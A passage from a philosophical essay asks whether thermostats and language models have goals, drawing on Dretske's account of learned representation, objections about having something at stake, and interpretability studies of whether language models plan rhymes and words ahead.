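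Both wasps were getting food to their offspring. The flexible one coped better when an entomologist interfered, but it would be odd to say that only she had a goal. It would be similarly odd to deny that the thermostat had one, because it kept the house between 70 and 74°F until its thermometer stuck, even though it predicted nothing.

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett points out that a single kind of causal chain explains everything a thermostat does that might look like goal-seeking. Someone who knows when the switch closes learns nothing more from hearing that the thermostat is doing what it can to keep the room near 68°F. A system that sometimes turns on a heater, sometimes asks for a window to be shut and sometimes tests its own thermometer would be different, because the outcome they serve is what these actions have in common. This is a good reason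 to find talk of goals more useful for flexible systems, but it doesn't show that the thermostat's behaviour is not directed at a temperature.

### Controllers that look ahead

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, distinguish more firmly between systems that rely on negative feedback, such as the thermostat they mention in a footnote, and systems that model what would happen if they acted in different ways. For a system with such a model, a goal is an intended future state that may or may not come about. They write that "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot".

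Looking ahead can keep the example room closer to its set point. Suppose guests visit for 20 minutes and their body heat warms the room by an extra 0.4°C a minute. Even with the cooler running, the room will then warm by 0.1°C a minute. If the room is at 24°C with the cooler off when they arrive, the thermostat won't start the cooler until 24.5°C, and the room will reach about 26.4°C by the time they leave. A controller given advance notice of the visit could compare several plans and start cooling a little over three minutes before the guests arrive. The room would then be at 23°C when they arrived and 25°C when they left, staying within a degree of the set point.

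Both controllers direct their behaviour at 24°C, and the forward-looking one does it better, which is a difference of degree by the standard set earlier. Beni and Friston would not necessarily disagree, because they are distinguishing kinds of goal-directedness. They call the forward-looking kind "genuine" agency only for lack of a better word, and do not insist that the other kinds are fake.

Prediction and search also don't cleanly separate thermostats from language models. The model predictive controller in the greenhouse experiments both predicted and searched, although its output was a pair of numbers, while a language model that answers "on" at 24.5°C may do neither. Predicting the next token is not the same as predicting what will happen to a room if the cooler starts, so showing that a language model represents outcomes in advance requires separate evidence.

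### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Some of that evidence comes from poetry. A model that has to finish a rhyming couplet might produce the same line in either of two ways. It could improvise, choosing each word as it comes and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could plan, choosing the last word first and writing a line that leads to it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a second network to break down the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

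A feature can be active without having any effect, so the researchers intervened. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended its line with "habit" instead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives the new ending as "a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed. The "rabbit" feature had been promoting comparisons such as "like a", which fit "starving rabbit" better than "habit". In another test, the researchers suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", trying different positions in the text one at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

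They also added "rabbit" or "green" to a random sample of 25 poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the added word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it had originally written a line ending in "night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

These results bear on persistence and plasticity. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model found another way to rhyme with "grab it", much as a system with a goal should. But when they inserted "green", which does not rhyme with "light", the model wrote a sensible line leading to "green" and gave up the rhyme that the planning was for. Inserting the word was like changing a thermostat's setting, and the model did not change it back.

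Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have failed to detect planning in the rest, or the model may not always plan. They describe their examples as success cases and report that the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

In later work, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use a stricter definition of planning. They require a representation that causes the model to write a later word (forward planning) and also to write earlier words that fit it (backward planning). Being able to read a future word from a model's internal activity is not enough, because the future output of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 is also predictable, even though the program has no plan.

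The simplest test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected answer is "accountant", so the next word should be "an", but a model can only get this right reliably if "accountant" is already influencing its choice. Of five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest always chose "a". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made successful models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying those features by five made failing models much better at it, but multiplying random features did not.

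The model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like one long word, and then choosing "an" would involve no planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also get the verb right in "there is 1 dog left", where a single unit is much less plausible. However, they found that even large Qwen-3 models rarely planned far ahead in rhyming couplets. The models often identified a rhyme early but didn't shape the rest of the line to suit it.

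Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tried to reproduce the effect at the line break in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Adding a word's feature there while the model composed the line made that word the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin then replaced all of the model's internal activity at the line break with activity from an almost identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin reads this as limiting where the original finding applies, not refuting it, since the models were far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

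*What's the plan?* (2026) reports more positive results from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In all of them, adding the average difference in activity between two kinds of text changed both forward and backward planning. The studies are easier to reconcile if one allows that a model may be able to write towards a word that researchers supply but seldom select such a word without intervention.

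At least one model has therefore represented an outcome before producing it and used that representation to choose its steps, which a thermostat never does. But the outcome was a word at the end of the same line. These experiments don't show that the model represented any effect on a reader or on physical surroundings, or that it kept any goal after finishing the couplet.

### How an indicator gets its job

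Learning might matter for a different reason, because it could explain whose goal a system pursues. Dretske used the thermostat to make this argument in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Stich's *Building Belief* (1990) and Ludwig's *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993) set out the argument before criticising it.

Dretske starts with indication. One thing indicates another if it occurs only when the other does, as smoke indicates fire. The curvature of a thermostat's metal strip indicates the temperature. But a representation must be able to be wrong, as in the argument about grounding, so to represent the temperature the strip must also have the *job* of indicating it, which a designer gave it.

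The next step is to distinguish triggering causes from structuring causes. In Ludwig's example, a thermostat turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68°F. The drop is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is that someone connected the thermostat to the heater, which explains why it turns on the heater and not the washing machine.

In a learner, the structuring cause is different from the strip's. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a bar, but only when a light is on. Some state of the rat's brain indicates the light. At first this state has no connection with pressing the bar, but training makes it cause the rat to press. The state gained control of the behaviour *because* it indicated the light, so Dretske concludes that what the state is about now helps to explain what the rat does. The strip gained its control because of a designer's beliefs about metal and temperature,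 and Dretske thought an explanation of the mind could not rely on such beliefs. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III* quotes him comparing the use of other people's attitudes as an ingredient of thought to making candy out of someone else's candy.

Training a language model seems to meet at least part of Dretske's condition. Suppose developers reward a model for running a simulated room well, and some internal state occurs mainly when the room is too warm. Commands to cool the room earn a reward when that state is present and lose one when it is absent, so training strengthens the connection between the state and those commands. No engineer has to pick out the state or know that it exists. In this respect the model resembles the rat more than the strip. The developers chose the model's reward, but the experimenter chose the rat's reward too.

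Desire is the harder part of the condition. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains that Dretske required a motivational state as well as an indicator. In his thermostat example, that state is the desired temperature. According to Ludwig, Dretske held that a learner's basic desire for something is its tendency to build connections that lead to it. A hungry rat keeps this tendency when it moves to the next box. Separate training software builds a language model's connections, and that software stops when training ends. By Dretske's standard, the trained model might therefore have something like beliefs about warm rooms without any desire for cool ones. One could count the training software as part of the system, much as Kenton and colleagues counted the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it.

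Stich doubts that training gives an indicator one definite job. The rat's brain state indicates that the light is on, that the experimenter has closed a switch, and that pressing the bar will now produce food. Dretske's account gives no basis for choosing one of these as its job. The problem is at least as serious for the model in the simulated room, whose internal state might have the job of indicating a warm room, a high number in the text, or a chance of reward. If someone later typed in a false temperature, a high number in the text might no longer go with a warm room or a chance of reward.

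Ludwig has two deeper objections. The first is that people don't need a history to act for reasons. If someone had come into existence five minutes ago with beliefs and desires, it would still make sense to say that she opened the window because she wanted fresh air. The second is that a state's job cannot explain why the state came to cause a behaviour, because it gets the job by coming to cause that behaviour. The state came to cause the behaviour only because it had indicated something.

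The five-minute person is a problem for Dretske's view of goals as well as of beliefs. Suppose an engineer typed in billions of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights exactly. Both models would run the room identically, and either would find another way to cool it if the cooler failed. It would be strange to say that only the trained model was aiming at 24°C. Dretske's account explains well how a system can acquire its own goal without a designer's intentions, but it gives no convincing reason to think that a system needs a history of learning to have one.

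Learning doesn't reliably separate language models from other controllers either. The reinforcement learning network in the greenhouse experiments also acquired its connections through training, and it produced no text.

### Something to lose

Another objection, which applies to both thermostats and language models, is that only a system with something at stake can have a goal, because otherwise no outcome is better or worse for it. The philosopher Hans Jonas criticised cybernetics on these grounds. *The Embodied Hijack* makes a related case about language models, contrasting them with living things, which maintain themselves, can come to harm, and continue through time. It argues that language models are highly intelligent but generate no goals of their own, unlike the tiny worm *C. elegans*, which has little intelligence.

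A worm that stops finding food will die, and its pursuit of food will end with it. Thermostats and chatbots do not depend on success in this way. A room reaching 35°C does not damage its thermostat. A chatbot that gives terrible advice about heating has the same weights afterwards, and its operator can keep copies of them on other machines.

But it is easy to give a thermostat something to lose. Suppose it sits in a sealed cabinet, runs the cabinet's cooler, and has electronics that will fail above 60°C. It now prevents its own destruction, yet it is the same device with the same switch, and it seems no more or less directed at its set point than before. A defender of the objection would reply that this is not real self-maintenance, because the thermostat does not build or repair itself as an organism does. That is fair, but it changes the requirement from having something to lose to being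 organised like a living thing.

Whether goals require that organisation depends on what "goal" means. Levin and Resnik hold that an agent need not be conscious or even alive, and their examples include viruses, computer programs and corporations. They reserve "purpose" for systems that can think about their own goals. Requiring that a system have something at stake likewise narrows the class of goals. The narrower class may be the right one for explaining what matters to an animal, but the requirement does not settle whether a system's behaviour is directed at an outcome.

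A related objection is that a thermostat's goal is really its maker's, but *The Road to Wanting* separates the two using the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that IBM built to beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers wanted fame and promotions, while Deep Blue searched through possible moves and steered the game. It would be a mistake to think that Deep Blue wanted its engineers to become famous, or that the engineers were searching through the moves. Similarly, a manufacturer's wish to sell thermostats explains why the device exists, but the device's behaviour is directed at controlling a temperature.

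The narrower notions matter more when the question is moral. Some philosophers connect agency with moral status, which a being has if its interests count for their own sake. A thermostat's kind of goal pursuit cannot plausibly be enough for that. An occupant who turns the dial from 24 to 26°C changes the thermostat's goal but does not wrong it. A frustrated goal presumably matters morally only if it matters to the system that has it, perhaps because the system feels something, or because it has desires of its own that it can weigh and reconsider. Writing a line of verse towards a chosen rhyme is closer to this than closing a switch, but it does not show that the model would mind if the line ended differently.
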